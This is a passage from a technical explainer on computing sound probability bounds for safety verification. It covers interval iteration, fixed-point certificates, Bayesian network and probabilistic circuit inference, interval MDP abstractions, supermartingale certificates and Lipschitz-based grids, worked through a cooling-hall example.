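Conditional probabilities also need bounds from both sides, because an upper bound on a ratio requires a lower bound on the denominator. Suppose the verifier can establish only that the probability of alarm and failure is between 0.0014 and 0.0015, and that the probability of an alarm is between 0.027 and 0.029. The sound upper bound on the probability of failure given an alarm is 0.0015 / 0.027, about 0.056. Dividing one upper bound by the other gives 0.0517, which is below the true value of 0.0524. With rarer evidence, such as an alarm with a probability of one in a million, an error of that size in the denominator could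 leave the verifier with no useful bound.

With unlimited time, the model must be exact about which transitions have probability 0. A hall that starts Normal never fails if its probability of becoming Hot is 0, but it eventually fails with probability 1 if that probability is 10⁻¹². So even a tiny error in a transition probability matters if it makes an impossible step possible. A time limit removes this problem, because a model that is wrong by at most ε about the probability of any event in a single step is wrong by at most nε about the probability of harm within n steps.

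Knowing how component failures are related can also be more useful than knowing each component's exact failure probability. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of two redundant components. If each fails with probability at most 1/n and the failures are independent, both fail with probability at most 1/n². For two pumps that each fail with probability 0.01, that is 0.0001. Without independence, the best sound bound is 0.01, because one power cut might stop both pumps. Measuring each pump's failure probability more precisely wouldn't show whether the failures are independent.

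### How value iteration goes wrong

Most tools for these models use value iteration, which starts by assigning 1 to every harmful state and 0 to every other state. In each round, it replaces the number at each non-harmful state with the average of the numbers at the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. In an MDP, it uses the action that gives the highest average. Apart from rounding errors, the numbers after n rounds are the exact (worst-case, in an MDP) probabilities of harm within n steps, so the verifier can answer a question with a time limit of n steps by running n rounds.

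Without a time limit, the numbers keep rising towards the true values, and the program needs a rule for when to stop. The usual rule is to stop when a round changes no number by more than some tolerance, such as 10⁻⁶. But a number that is rising slowly may still be far below its true value, so this rule gives no guarantee about the result, as Haddad and Monmege (2016) pointed out in *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs*. PRISM, a widely used verification tool, relied on this rule.

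On the second hall, with a tolerance of 0.002, the rule stops after two rounds and returns 0.0016 when the true answer is 1. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, it stops after about 4,700 rounds at 0.99936, an error roughly 640 times the tolerance. Real tools usually avoid this mistake by first searching the model for states where the probability is exactly 0 or 1, but that search doesn't help when the answer is in between. In *Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker*, Baier, Klein and colleagues tried a 41-state model where the correct answer is 0.5. PRISM returned about 0.1943, and another tool, MRMC, returned 0.

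The rule fails on a simple model of this size. From the start state, the system steps onto one of two tracks with equal probability. Each track is 20 steps long, and one ends in harm while the other ends in permanent safety. After the first step, the system moves forward with probability ½ and otherwise returns to the start state. By symmetry, the probability of harm is ½.

In the first round of value iteration, the estimated probability of harm for the state one step from harm rises from 0 to ½. In the second, the estimate for the state two steps away rises to ¼, and nothing else changes. This continues until round 20, when the estimate for the start rises to 1/2²⁰, or about 0.00000095. That change is less than 10⁻⁶, so the program stops and reports a risk of less than one in a million. The error is also dangerous because it makes the risk look too low, as it always does when the estimates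 approach the probability of harm from below.

### Closing in from both sides

Haddad and Monmege's remedy, interval iteration, runs a second copy of the computation that approaches the true values from above. This copy starts at 0 for states where harm is impossible and at 1 for all others. The lower bounds from the first copy only rise, the upper bounds from the second only fall, and the true values always lie between them. The program stops when the two are close enough. A verifier that only has to approve a policy can stop earlier, once the upper bound falls below the permitted probability of harm.

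The upper bounds can get stuck above the true probability. Suppose an operator can leave a machine idle or start it, and starting it causes harm with probability 0.3 and otherwise shuts it down safely and permanently. The highest probability of harm is 0.3. But the upper bound for the idle state starts at 1, and each round takes the larger of 1 (for waiting) and 0.3 (for starting), so it stays at 1. To prevent this, Haddad and Monmege first find every group of states in which some choice of actions could keep the system forever. When the question is about the highest probability, they merge each group into a single state and remove the actions that stay inside it. In this example, only starting the machine remains, and the upper bound drops to 0.3 in one round. Finding these groups takes polynomial time.

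They also prove a bound on how fast the gap closes. Let η be the smallest positive probability in the model. After the merging, the system has at least an η^I chance of reaching a final state within some fixed number of steps I, whatever state it starts from and whatever choices are made. The chance that it has not reached a final state after nI steps is therefore at most (1 − η^I)ⁿ, and the gap is no larger than this.

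For the two tracks, η is ½ and I is 20, so the theorem guarantees a gap of 10⁻⁶ after about 290 million rounds. The actual number needed is about 22 million, which is still a lot for 41 states, and doubling the length of the tracks would multiply it by about a million. Most models converge much faster. *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* (2023) notes that convergence typically takes far fewer steps than the exponential bound suggests. On one example in *Sound Value Iteration* (2018), PRISM and another tool, Storm, each needed roughly 300,000 rounds.

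Solving the equations directly would give ½ for the two tracks at once. MDPs can be solved exactly in polynomial time, but Haddad and Monmege say that the methods for doing so don't seem to scale to large systems. More recent experiments, described next, are more favorable to exact methods.

### Certificates

Interval iteration is sound only if the program that runs it has no bugs. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) mentions a published algorithm with an omission that testing could easily have missed, because it shows up on only 1 of 78 benchmark models.

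In *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) make the program output a certificate so that users don't have to trust the program itself. For an upper bound on the probability of harm, the certificate lists one number per state, which must be 1 for every harmful state. The checker runs one round of value iteration on the list. If no number increases, every number is a sound upper bound. This works because value iteration from zero starts below the list and each round preserves the order, so its values never exceed those in the list.

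Suppose the owners of the second hall may also retire it. Each hour, a Normal hall becomes Hot with probability 0.02, retires safely for good with probability 0.01, and otherwise stays Normal. The true probability of ever failing is about 0.138 from Normal and 0.207 from Hot. A certificate can use the upper bounds 0.14 and 0.21, with 0 for Retired and 1 for Failed. Updating these values by one hour gives 0.97 × 0.14 + 0.02 × 0.21 = 0.14 for Normal and 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.14 = 0.2088 for Hot. Neither result is higher than the value it replaces, so the bounds hold regardless of how they were found.

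The check accepts only correct upper bounds, but it doesn't accept all of them. For example, if the list has 0.5 for both Normal and Hot, both numbers are well above the true values, but one round gives 0.54 for Hot, so the checker rejects the list.

Lower bounds need an extra condition, because a list with 1 at every state, including Retired, also stays the same after a round and would seem to prove that the hall certainly fails. Chatterjee and colleagues rule this out by adding a distance to harm for each state. A state that can't reach harm has infinite distance and must have the number 0. When the question is about the highest probability, the distance may only use actions that keep the bound valid. Upper bounds, which matter most for safety, are simpler to certify because they don't need these distances. The exception is a probability conditioned on evidence, where the verifier needs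 a lower bound for the denominator.

Storm, extended to produce certificates, certified about nine in ten of the test models. With exact arithmetic, producing a certificate usually took no more than twice as long as computing the answer alone. With interval iteration, it took about 1.5 to 4 times as long. Each method solved many models that the other couldn't. Models with up to 100,000 states usually took less than a minute, and those with more than ten million usually ran out of time.

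Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds each result to the nearest number it can represent, which can make a bound slightly wrong. Standard interval iteration produced many invalid certificates for this reason. Rounding upper bounds up and lower bounds down fixes the problem. Kohlen and colleagues used the same idea to write a version of interval iteration that they proved correct in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs. On 49 benchmarks with one million to 100 million states, it ran about as fast as unverified code. Their theorem guarantees that the bounds are sound but not that they will converge when rounded, although they came within 10⁻⁶ of each other in every test.

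Both groups leave part of the process unproved, including the step that turns a model description into a table of states. A bug in that step would give a correct proof about the wrong model.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that people can check a proof with little computation even if they don't trust the AI system that produced it. Certificates can be checked in the same way, since an untrusted system could supply the list of numbers. But the list is as long as the list of states, so the amount of computation depends on the size of the model. The two-sided approach is also being extended to harder settings. For example, *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* (2025) covers games where the controller and an attacker move at the same time.

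### How hard can it get?

So far the models have been explicit lists of states, but a model with many interacting parts is usually written in a more compact form, such as a Bayesian network. The network consists of variables connected by arrows that form no cycles. Each variable has a table that gives its distribution for each combination of values of its parents, the variables whose arrows point to it. Thirty yes-or-no variables have about a billion joint values, but if each has at most two parents, the network needs at most 120 table rows.

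Exact inference can be hard even in a compact Bayesian network. A network can represent any logical formula with n variables by using n fair coins to set them and one more variable for each "and", "or" and "not" to compute the formula step by step. The probability that the formula comes out true is then the number of assignments that make it true, divided by 2ⁿ. For "(a or b) and (not a or c)", it is 4/8. An algorithm for exact inference in every Bayesian network could therefore count the solutions of every formula. Counting them is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions of any puzzle whose solutions are quick to check, and no known algorithm does it in polynomial time.

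Estimating the probability of an event is much easier. About 40,000 simulated runs of any network give an estimate that is within 0.01 of the truth with 99.9 percent confidence, however many variables there are. (A statistical guarantee like this is weaker than a sound bound.)

Even a rough approximation of a probability can be hard to compute when the probability is conditioned on evidence. Suppose we toss a fair coin to set each variable in a formula, then toss one more coin. The evidence is that either the last coin lands heads and the formula is true, or it lands tails and every variable is true. Only one assignment makes every variable true, so if the formula has k solutions, the probability of heads given the evidence is k/(k + 1). This is 0 if there is no solution and at least ½ if there is one. An algorithm that always came within 0.2 of the right answer could therefore determine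 whether any formula has a solution, which is NP-hard. Simulation fails here because the evidence almost never occurs. The hall's alarm doesn't pose this problem, since it sounds in about one run in 36.

If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no verifier can be both fast and accurate for every Bayesian network with every kind of evidence. A particular network may still be easy. For example, the second hall over 24 hours is a network with one variable per hour. Its states can form 3²⁴ sequences, about 282 billion, but each hour depends only on the one before, so the verifier only has to update three numbers 24 times. The hardness results also rule out a general method that always finds a tight bound quickly, but a sound upper bound is always available because no probability exceeds 1.

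Engineers can check whether their network has a convenient shape. There is no reason to expect a learned model to have one unless its designers build it in.

### Probabilistic circuits

The leaves of a probabilistic circuit are simple distributions over single variables, and its inner nodes are products and weighted averages. This structure makes the circuit easy to compute with if it is decomposable and smooth. Decomposable means that the inputs to a product never share a variable, and smooth means that all inputs to a weighted average have the same variables.

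Here is a circuit with four leaves. With probability 0.8 a hall has a good maintenance team, and then its filter is clogged with probability 0.1 and the hall is Hot with probability 0.02. With probability 0.2 the team is poor, and the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.3. Within each case, the filter and the temperature are independent. Each case is a product of two leaves, and the circuit averages the two products:

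P(clogged and Hot) = 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.0376

To get the probability that the hall is Hot whatever the state of the filter, the verifier sets both filter leaves to 1 and evaluates the circuit again:

P(Hot) = 0.8 × 1 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 1 × 0.3 = 0.076

The probability of a clogged filter given a Hot hall is 0.0376 / 0.076, or about 0.49, compared with 0.2 before anyone checks the temperature. Each of these evaluations visits every node once, so the time grows linearly with the size of the circuit. This linear time applies even to exact probabilities given evidence, which are hard to compute for Bayesian networks in general.

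Without the two conditions, setting leaves to 1 gives wrong answers. Suppose a product contains the leaf "clogged with probability 0.6" twice. Adding the product's values for a clogged and a clean filter gives 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, but setting both leaves to 1 gives 1. If one input to an average leaves out the filter, the correct sum counts that input twice, once for each state of the filter, but setting leaves to 1 counts it only once.

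Not every question becomes easy. To find the most likely combination of filter and temperature, the verifier can't simply find the best combination in each case, because the two cases may favour different ones. It can still get a bound this way. The best values in each case give 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.790. The true maximum is 0.762, for a clean filter and a Normal hall. (This example treats every hall that isn't Hot as Normal.)

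The main limitation is the circuit's size. Any Bayesian network with finitely many joint values has an equivalent circuit, but the circuit may be exponentially larger than the network. The problem is still hard, but people discover this before they rely on the model, when the circuit turns out to be too big to build.

### Bounds for programs

A probabilistic program with continuous unknowns may have no convenient circuit, and its posterior may have no formula. A verifier can still bound the posterior by dividing the space of possible random choices into boxes, as it can with a neural network's inputs.

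Suppose engineers don't know the hourly probability p that a certain Hot hall fails. Before seeing any data, they treat every value from 0 to 0.4 as equally likely. Then the hall survives ten Hot hours. What is the posterior probability that p is above 0.2?

For a given p, the probability of surviving is (1 − p)¹⁰, which falls as p grows. Cut the range of p into four boxes of width 0.1. On each box, the value at the left end is an upper bound and the value at the right end is a lower bound. Multiplying by the width and adding up the boxes bounds the total weight on each side of 0.2:

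| Range of p | Lower bound on weight | Upper bound on weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.0456 | 0.1349 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.0034 | 0.0136 |

The posterior probability that p is above 0.2 is the weight in the second row divided by the total weight. Its upper bound uses the largest possible weight for the second row and the smallest for the first, which gives 0.0136 / (0.0136 + 0.0456), or about 0.23. The opposite choice gives the lower bound, 0.025. The true value is 0.083. With eight boxes, the bounds narrow to 0.046 and 0.141, and with 400 boxes, to 0.0817 and 0.0835.

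If the decision only requires this probability to be below 0.25, four boxes are enough. The verifier can also split only the boxes that contribute most to the gap.

No finite set of boxes covers a loop that could run forever, so the verifier again has to stop early and allow for the unfinished runs. If the loop continues with probability at most ½ each time, at most one run in a million is unfinished after 20 rounds. As long as no run can have a weight above 1, the verifier can add this remainder to whichever side makes the bound worse. But the remainder has to be small compared with the total weight of the evidence, so one in a million may be too much when the evidence is very rare.

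As with neural networks, the number of boxes can become unmanageable. Ten unknowns, each cut into 400 parts, give about 10²⁶ boxes. But if there is one unknown in each of ten halls that don't affect one another, and each hall has its own data, the verifier can bound each hall separately and multiply the results, which takes only 4,000 boxes.

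## Must the state space be finite or bounded?

The state space doesn't have to be finite or bounded for a verifier to compute a sound bound, but the work is much easier if it is. Both cooling halls so far had three states, whereas a real hall's temperature can take any value in a range, and a real building has many parts. Most methods for larger spaces start by replacing them with a finite model.

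### How fast finite models grow

In a finite model, the verifier can store one number per state and update all the numbers in each round, as value iteration does. But the number of states grows exponentially with the number of components, a problem known as state explosion. Twenty components with ten states each have 10²⁰ joint states, and storing one byte for each would fill 100 million one-terabyte drives. According to *Effective Stochastic Automata Model Checking by Interval Abstraction (extended version)* (2026), tools for MDPs can solve models with hundreds of millions of states on standard hardware. That is enough for eight of these components, but probably not for ten.

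The verifier can sometimes merge states without changing the result. Suppose the twenty components are identical pumps that affect one another only through how many pumps are in each condition, and the specification also depends only on these counts. The verifier can then track the counts instead of each pump's condition. Twenty identical pumps can be distributed over ten conditions in only 10,015,005 ways, which is a manageable number.

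If the pumps differ slightly, merged states no longer behave exactly alike, so one transition probability can't describe them all. *Approximate Abstractions of Markov Chains with Interval Decision Processes (Extended Version)* (Zacchia Lun, Wheatley and colleagues, 2018) shrinks large finite models by using ranges of probabilities for the merged states. The same idea works when the detailed model has infinitely many states.

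### From temperatures to ranges

Suppose the second hall is Normal from 20 up to 28 degrees and Hot from 28 up to 36. Each hour, the temperature T of a Normal hall changes to 10 + 0.5 × T + w, where w is a random disturbance from machines and weather. The disturbance is between 0 and 4 degrees with probability 0.97, between 4 and 8 with probability 0.02, and between 8 and 12 with probability 0.01.

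The verifier can't calculate a separate transition probability for each of infinitely many temperatures. Instead, it works out where the whole Normal region can go. Without the disturbance, temperatures from 20 to 28 move to between 20 and 24. The verifier then adds each range of disturbances:

- A disturbance of 0 to 4 degrees gives 20 to 28, so the hall stays Normal.
- A disturbance of 4 to 8 degrees gives 24 to 32, so the hall may be Normal or Hot.
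- A disturbance of 8 to 12 degrees gives 28 to 36, so the hall becomes Hot.

The probability of moving from Normal to Hot is at least 0.01, since the largest disturbances always cause it, and at most 0.03, since the middle ones might. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) uses the general rule that the lower bound for a region is the total probability of the disturbances that always lead into it, and the upper bound is the total probability of those that can. Other methods derive the ranges from a Lipschitz constant or from samples, though ranges estimated from samples hold only with a certain statistical confidence.

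Suppose also that a Hot hall fails with a probability that rises from 0.05 at 28 degrees to 0.10 at 36, and otherwise returns to Normal. The hall now has a finite model with ranges:

| State now | Next hour | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Hot | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Normal | Normal | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| Hot | Failed | 0.05 to 0.10 |
| Hot | Normal | 0.90 to 0.95 |

This is an interval Markov decision process (IMDP). *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a finite set of states and actions with a lower and an upper probability for every transition. For each state and action, the lower probabilities must add up to at most 1 and the upper ones to at least 1, so that at least one distribution fits. An imaginary opponent called "nature" then picks any distribution that fits, and may pick a different one each time.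 Letting the distribution change suits the hall, whose exact temperature changes from hour to hour, but would be needlessly pessimistic for a probability that is fixed and unknown.

### Which errors may an abstraction make?

Dalrymple and colleagues define a sound abstraction by comparing two ways to predict one step from a detailed state, such as 25 degrees. The first is to run the detailed model for an hour and then look up the region containing the new temperature. The second is to look up the region first and then run the abstract model for an hour. The abstraction is sound if, for every detailed state, the second way allows every result that the first allows. They write this as f # a ⪯ a # g, where f is the detailed model, a is the lookup, g is the abstract model and # means "followed by".

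So a sound abstraction must include every behaviour of the detailed model, and it may include others. The hall's IMDP allows a transition probability of 0.03 every hour, as if the hall were always at the top of the Normal range, although most disturbances would let a hall at 28 degrees cool down. Because the abstraction only adds behaviours, the true probability of harm lies between the lowest and highest probabilities in the abstract model. The verifier therefore won't approve an unsafe policy, though it may reject a safe one. *Robustly Complete Finite-State Abstractions for Verification of Stochastic Systems* (2022) proves that the interval the abstract model returns always contains the true probability for systems that evolve in discrete time steps under random disturbances.

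Abstraction in this sense differs from approximation. ARIA's 2024 call for proposals lists them separately and uses approximation to mean that the behaviours of two models differ by a bounded distance. An approximate model can be wrong in either direction, so the verifier has to allow for the largest possible error to get a sound bound.

If a controller sets the pump differently at 23 and 27 degrees, both within the Normal region, the ranges for that region also have to cover both actions. Gracia and Lahijanian avoid this when they construct a controller by choosing one action per region in the abstract model and using it at every point of the region.

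### The three-hour bound

The verifier can now compute how likely the hall is to fail within three hours. Let U(n, s) be the highest probability of failure within n hours from state s, with U(0, s) = 0 for Normal and Hot. In each round, nature picks the worst values from the ranges:

- U(n, Normal) is the maximum of p × U(n − 1, Hot) + (1 − p) × U(n − 1, Normal), for p from 0.01 to 0.03.
- U(n, Hot) is the maximum of q + (1 − q) × U(n − 1, Normal), for q from 0.05 to 0.10.

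Replacing each maximum with a minimum gives the lowest probability of failure. The results are:

| Hours left | From Normal | From Hot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.05 to 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.0005 to 0.003 | 0.05 to 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.000995 to 0.00591 | 0.0505 to 0.1027 |

The upper bound for three hours is 0.03 × 0.10 + 0.97 × 0.003 = 0.00591, and the lower bound is 0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.0005 = 0.000995. If the specification allows a failure probability of 0.01, the hall passes. If it allows only 0.0005, the hall fails whatever its exact temperature. A limit of 0.004 lies between the two bounds, so the verifier can't prove that the hall meets the limit or that it breaks it, and must withhold approval until someone narrows the ranges.

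When a state has many possible successors, nature can choose from a great many extreme distributions. Bahmani and colleagues give a formula by which a state with 21 successors can have almost 3.9 million such distributions. The verifier can find the worst one without trying them all. It gives every successor its minimum probability, then assigns the remaining probability to the most dangerous successor until that one reaches its maximum, then to the next most dangerous, and so on.

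### Refining the regions

To narrow the hall's ranges, the engineers can split Normal into Cool (20 to 24 degrees) and Warm (24 to 28). They also need a finer table of disturbances:

| Disturbance in degrees | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0.80 |
| 2 to 4 | 0.17 |
| 4 to 6 | 0.015 |
| 6 to 8 | 0.005 |
| 8 to 12 | 0.01 |

The same method gives a Cool hall a probability of 0.01 to 0.015 of becoming Hot, 0.015 to 0.19 of becoming Warm, and 0.80 to 0.97 of staying Cool. A Warm hall becomes Hot with probability 0.015 to 0.03. With two hours left, the worst-case probability of failure is 0.0015 from Cool, 0.003 from Warm and 0.10 from Hot.

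For a Cool hall with three hours left, the minimum probabilities add up to 0.825, which leaves 0.175 to assign. In the worst case, the verifier adds 0.005 to Hot, which reaches its maximum of 0.015, and the other 0.17 to Warm, which rises to 0.185. The probability of failure is then 0.015 × 0.10 + 0.185 × 0.003 + 0.80 × 0.0015 = 0.003255, which is below 0.004. The verifier can therefore approve a hall that starts below 24 degrees. For a Warm hall the upper bound is still 0.00591, so the engineers would have to split that region again or cool the hall before they start.

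Dalrymple and colleagues note that a more abstract state space can make verification easier but predictions less accurate. Gracia and Lahijanian measured this trade-off on a small wheeled robot that has to reach a target without entering forbidden areas. With 901 regions, the upper and lower bounds on success in the interval model differed by 0.156 on average. With 5,626 regions, the gap fell to 0.048, but computing the bounds and the controller took about 17 minutes instead of 37 seconds.

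The number of regions also grows exponentially with the number of variables. Gracia and Lahijanian tested a temperature controller on buildings with two, three and four rooms. They cut each room's temperature range into 12 parts and added one state for everything outside, so the models had 145, 1,729 and 20,737 states. Eight rooms would need about 430 million states, and ten would need 62 billion. The average gap between the bounds also grew, from 0.031 to 0.066 to 0.150. A tool called StocHy can handle more variables because it refines regions only where it helps. *StocHy* (2019) reports that the tool verified models with up to 12 continuous variables. With 12 variables, a uniform grid of 12 parts per variable would need almost nine trillion regions.

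Smaller regions don't always give a tighter interval model. Suppose a disturbance always sends the system into one region. If that region is split in two, the disturbance may not be guaranteed to reach either half, so both halves can get a minimum probability of 0. Gracia and Lahijanian show this with five equally likely ranges of disturbance, each of which can lead to two neighbouring regions. Every minimum is 0, so the model allows the system to avoid both of the last two regions, although the real system enters one or the other with probability at least 1/5.

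They fix this by keeping the probability of each disturbance range exact and letting nature choose only among the regions that range can lead to. They prove that for the same regions and disturbance ranges, the bounds are never looser than those of the interval model. For four rooms, the average gap fell from 0.150 to 0.021, though computing the bounds took about seven minutes instead of one. Sound bounds can still be loose. On a harder robot model with 27,001 regions and a coarse division of the disturbances, the interval model guaranteed an average success probability of only 0.048, while the robot succeeded in about 87 percent of simulated runs. The new method raised the guarantee to 0.411.

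### What does boundedness add?

In ordinary finite-dimensional space, a set is compact if it is bounded and includes its edges. Finitely many cells can cover a compact set, however small the cells have to be. An unbounded set needs infinitely many small cells or at least one unbounded cell, such as "above 36 degrees". A single set of ranges for that cell would have to hold for a hall at 37 degrees and one at 5,000, so it would be almost uninformative.

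A bounded region isn't enough if the system can leave it. The hall's table holds only if no disturbance exceeds 12 degrees, but a fire could heat the hall by more. Many simulators clip such values to the edge of the range, which would represent a burning hall as one at 36 degrees with at least a 90 percent chance of returning to Normal. A verifier that used the clipped model could approve a dangerous hall.

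The simplest remedy is to add a state called Outside that the hall never leaves, and to count it as harm. Gracia and Lahijanian treat everything beyond their safe region this way. This overstates the danger when the real system could return unharmed, so it gives a sound upper bound on harm. For a lower bound, the verifier has to count Outside as safe, unless leaving the region breaches the specification.

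The engineers then need a tail bound, which is a limit on the probability of extreme disturbances. If a disturbance exceeds 12 degrees with probability at most 0.0001 in any hour, this adds at most 0.0003 to the three-hour failure probability. The Cool hall's bound rises to 0.003555, which is still below 0.004. Over 30 days, however, the same tail could add as much as 0.072, exceeding even a limit of 0.05. For a specification that covers a month, the engineers would have to model higher temperatures so that fewer disturbances fall outside the modeled range.

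How far the range must extend to make the tail probability small depends on the distribution. The robot's disturbances follow a normal distribution, and Gracia and Lahijanian cut them off at seven standard deviations. The probability that a disturbance falls outside that range is about five in a trillion per step. If the tail probability were instead inversely proportional to the size of the disturbance, making it ten times smaller would require a range ten times as large. But nobody can establish a probability of five in a trillion by watching a real robot.

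Whether a range of probabilities includes 0 also matters when there is no time limit. Bahmani and colleagues call an IMDP stable if every transition either has a minimum probability above 0 or is impossible. Suppose a broken hall is repaired each day with probability between 0.001 and 0.2. The repair will happen eventually, whichever probability in that range applies each day. If the range starts at 0, the probability could be 0 every day and the repair may never happen. Bahmani and colleagues prove that standard methods for MDPs carry over to stable models, while unstable ones require methods designed for games against an opponent.

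### Certificates for unbounded spaces

A verifier can sometimes avoid using cells. Suppose the owners of the hall have a repair fund that starts at £20,000 and has no upper limit. Each month it gains £1,000 with probability 0.7 or loses £1,000 with probability 0.3. The problem is to find the probability that the fund ever runs out.

Let V(x) = (3/7)ˣ, where x is the fund in thousands of pounds. After one month, the expected value of V is 0.7 × (3/7)ˣ⁺¹ + 0.3 × (3/7)ˣ⁻¹, which simplifies to (3/7)ˣ, so V does not increase on average. V is never negative and equals 1 when the fund is empty, so if the probability of running out were greater than V(x), the expected value of V would eventually exceed its starting value. For a fund that starts at £20,000, the probability is therefore at most (3/7)²⁰, or about 4 in 100 million. This argument covers infinitely many states and unlimited time.

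A function whose expected value never increases gives a supermartingale. Such a function works like the certificates for finite models, but it is a formula instead of a list of numbers. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (2025) uses these functions to bound the probability that a system ever leaves a chosen region. The verifier can then add this bound to one computed inside the region, as it would with a tail bound.

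The same paper proves that for general state spaces and a large class of specifications, certificates exist that come as close as desired to the true probability. This is consistent with the result that no checkable certificate format covers every safe neural network, because a suitable function can exist without having a formula that a checker can use.

Finding a formula is the hard part. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) automates this search when polynomial inequalities can describe the system's dynamics and controllers. An algorithm finds the coefficients for a fixed certificate template. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) shows that reinforcement learning could supply certificates too. A value function estimates future reward from each state. With suitably designed rewards,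 the value function of a policy that meets the specification contains a certificate. This result is theoretical, and a network's learned approximation of the value function would still need checking. Gracia and Lahijanian consider barrier certificates, a related type, to be more conservative than finite abstractions.

### What "σ-compact" means

Ammann's 2026 plan is to allow even infinite-dimensional state spaces, "constraining only to σ-compact". A space is σ-compact if a sequence of compact sets covers it. The number line is σ-compact because the intervals from −1 to 1, −2 to 2, and so on cover every number. Ordinary space with any finite number of dimensions is also σ-compact.

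Infinite-dimensional spaces arise when the state is a whole function, such as the temperature at every point along a wall. A bounded set of temperature profiles needn't be compact, since a profile can have arbitrarily many narrow spikes in different places. If the distance between two profiles is their largest difference in temperature, the space of all continuous profiles isn't even σ-compact. But the profiles that stay within 50 degrees of zero and never change by more than 5 degrees per metre form a compact set. Raising both limits repeatedly gives a sequence of compact sets that covers every profile whose slope is bounded. The condition therefore allows many infinite-dimensional models, if their states are regular enough.

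One plausible reason for requiring σ-compactness is that it makes tail bounds possible. A σ-compact space is a countable union of compact sets, so for any single probability distribution, finitely many of those sets contain all but an arbitrarily small share of the probability, such as one part in a million. The verifier can analyze only those sets and count the remaining probability as probability of harm.

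The condition doesn't specify how many sets the verifier needs, and with nondeterminism there may be no number that is always enough. If a model only requires the disturbance to be a whole number of degrees, the disturbance can exceed any fixed limit. Even when the compact sets are known, covering them may take far too many cells. The condition makes a finite approximation possible in principle, but a modeller still needs an actual tail bound or a certificate.

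### Hidden states

A verifier may have to handle a continuous space even when the world has finitely many states, because the controller may not know which state the world is in. One example is the earlier version of the second hall with exact probabilities, 0.02 for becoming Hot and 0.08 for failing when Hot. The controller can't see the temperature, but it would notice a failure at once. Its only other information is the alarm, which sounds with probability 0.9 if the hall is Hot and 0.01 if it is Normal.

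The controller's belief state is its probability distribution over the hall's possible states given everything it has observed. While the hall is running, this is a single number, the probability that the hall is Hot. An hour after a Normal start, that probability is 0.65 if the alarm sounds and 0.002 if it doesn't. If the alarm sounds again an hour later, the probability falls to 0.40, because a Hot hall never stays Hot for a second hour in this model. The alarm has two possible readings each hour, so a day has up to 2²⁴ (about 17 million) alarm histories, and each can produce a different belief.

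Suppose the policy shuts the machines down whenever the probability that the hall is Hot exceeds 0.5. To predict what this policy does, the verifier has to track both the hall's true state and the controller's belief, which can take any value from 0 to 1. This range is compact, so the verifier can cut it into cells and compute bounds as it did for temperature.

That becomes much harder with more hidden states. A belief over 100 states has 99 independent numbers, and there are about 43 trillion ways to distribute probability among the states in steps of one tenth. The space of beliefs is still bounded, but this doesn't help much in so many dimensions.

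The engineers can avoid beliefs by limiting the controller's memory. A controller that remembers only the last three alarm readings, rather than the whole history of observations, has eight possible memories. Combined with the hall's three states, this gives at most 24 states, so verification is again a finite problem. However, a controller with a longer memory might perform better.

The verifier can also simplify the problem by assuming that an attacker sees the hidden state. This gives the attacker more options, so it can only raise the worst-case probability of harm, and the upper bound stays sound. Making the same assumption about the controller would be unsound, because the verifier could find a safe policy that relies on seeing the temperature when the real controller has only the alarm.

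## What do Lipschitz constants and reachable sets make possible?

The cooling hall's temperature was easy to divide into regions because a simple formula gave the next hour's value. When a neural network computes the next state, a verifier can evaluate it at individual points, but a continuous range has infinitely many. To cover the whole range, the verifier can use a Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the output can vary between the points it checks, or it can take a whole region of inputs at once and compute a set that contains every possible output.

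### Checking a grid

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which the function can stretch the distance between two inputs. A proof can also use any larger number as an upper bound.

Suppose a network takes two sensor readings, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and outputs the probability that a hall fails in the next hour. Its Lipschitz constant is 10 when the distance between two inputs is measured as the larger of the differences in the two readings. The specification requires an output of at most 0.3. The verifier cuts the square of possible readings into cells with a half-width of 0.01 and evaluates the network at the centre of each. No point in a cell is more than 0.01 from the centre, so the output there can be at most 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 higher than at the centre. If the output is at most 0.2 at every centre, it is therefore at most 0.3 everywhere, and the proof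 takes 50 × 50 = 2,500 evaluations.

With six readings, the same proof takes 50⁶ evaluations, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁰. If the engineers could show only that the constant is at most 20, the cells would have to be half as wide, and the proof would need 10,000 cells for two readings and 10¹² for six. A loose estimate of the constant therefore adds far more evaluations in high dimensions.

Engineers can't get a sound Lipschitz constant by testing the network and taking the steepest slope they see, because a steeper one may lie between the test points. A function that jumps has no finite Lipschitz constant, so if a pump switches on at 28 degrees, the verifier has to treat temperatures above and below 28 separately.

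### A certificate that falls on average

A grid can also support a claim about unlimited time if the verifier uses it to check a certificate. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) does this for specifications that require a system to reach a target with probability at least p without first entering an unsafe region. For example, a robot may need to reach its charger without hitting a wall. This specification makes sense without a time limit because the robot's task ends at the charger, whereas the cooling hall was certain to fail eventually.

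Their certificate is a function V that assigns each state a number that is never negative. It has to meet three further conditions:

- At every possible starting state, V is at most 1.
- At every unsafe state, V is at least 1/(1 − p).
- At every state outside the target where V is at most 1/(1 − p), the expected value of V one step later is lower than the current value by at least some fixed ε > 0.

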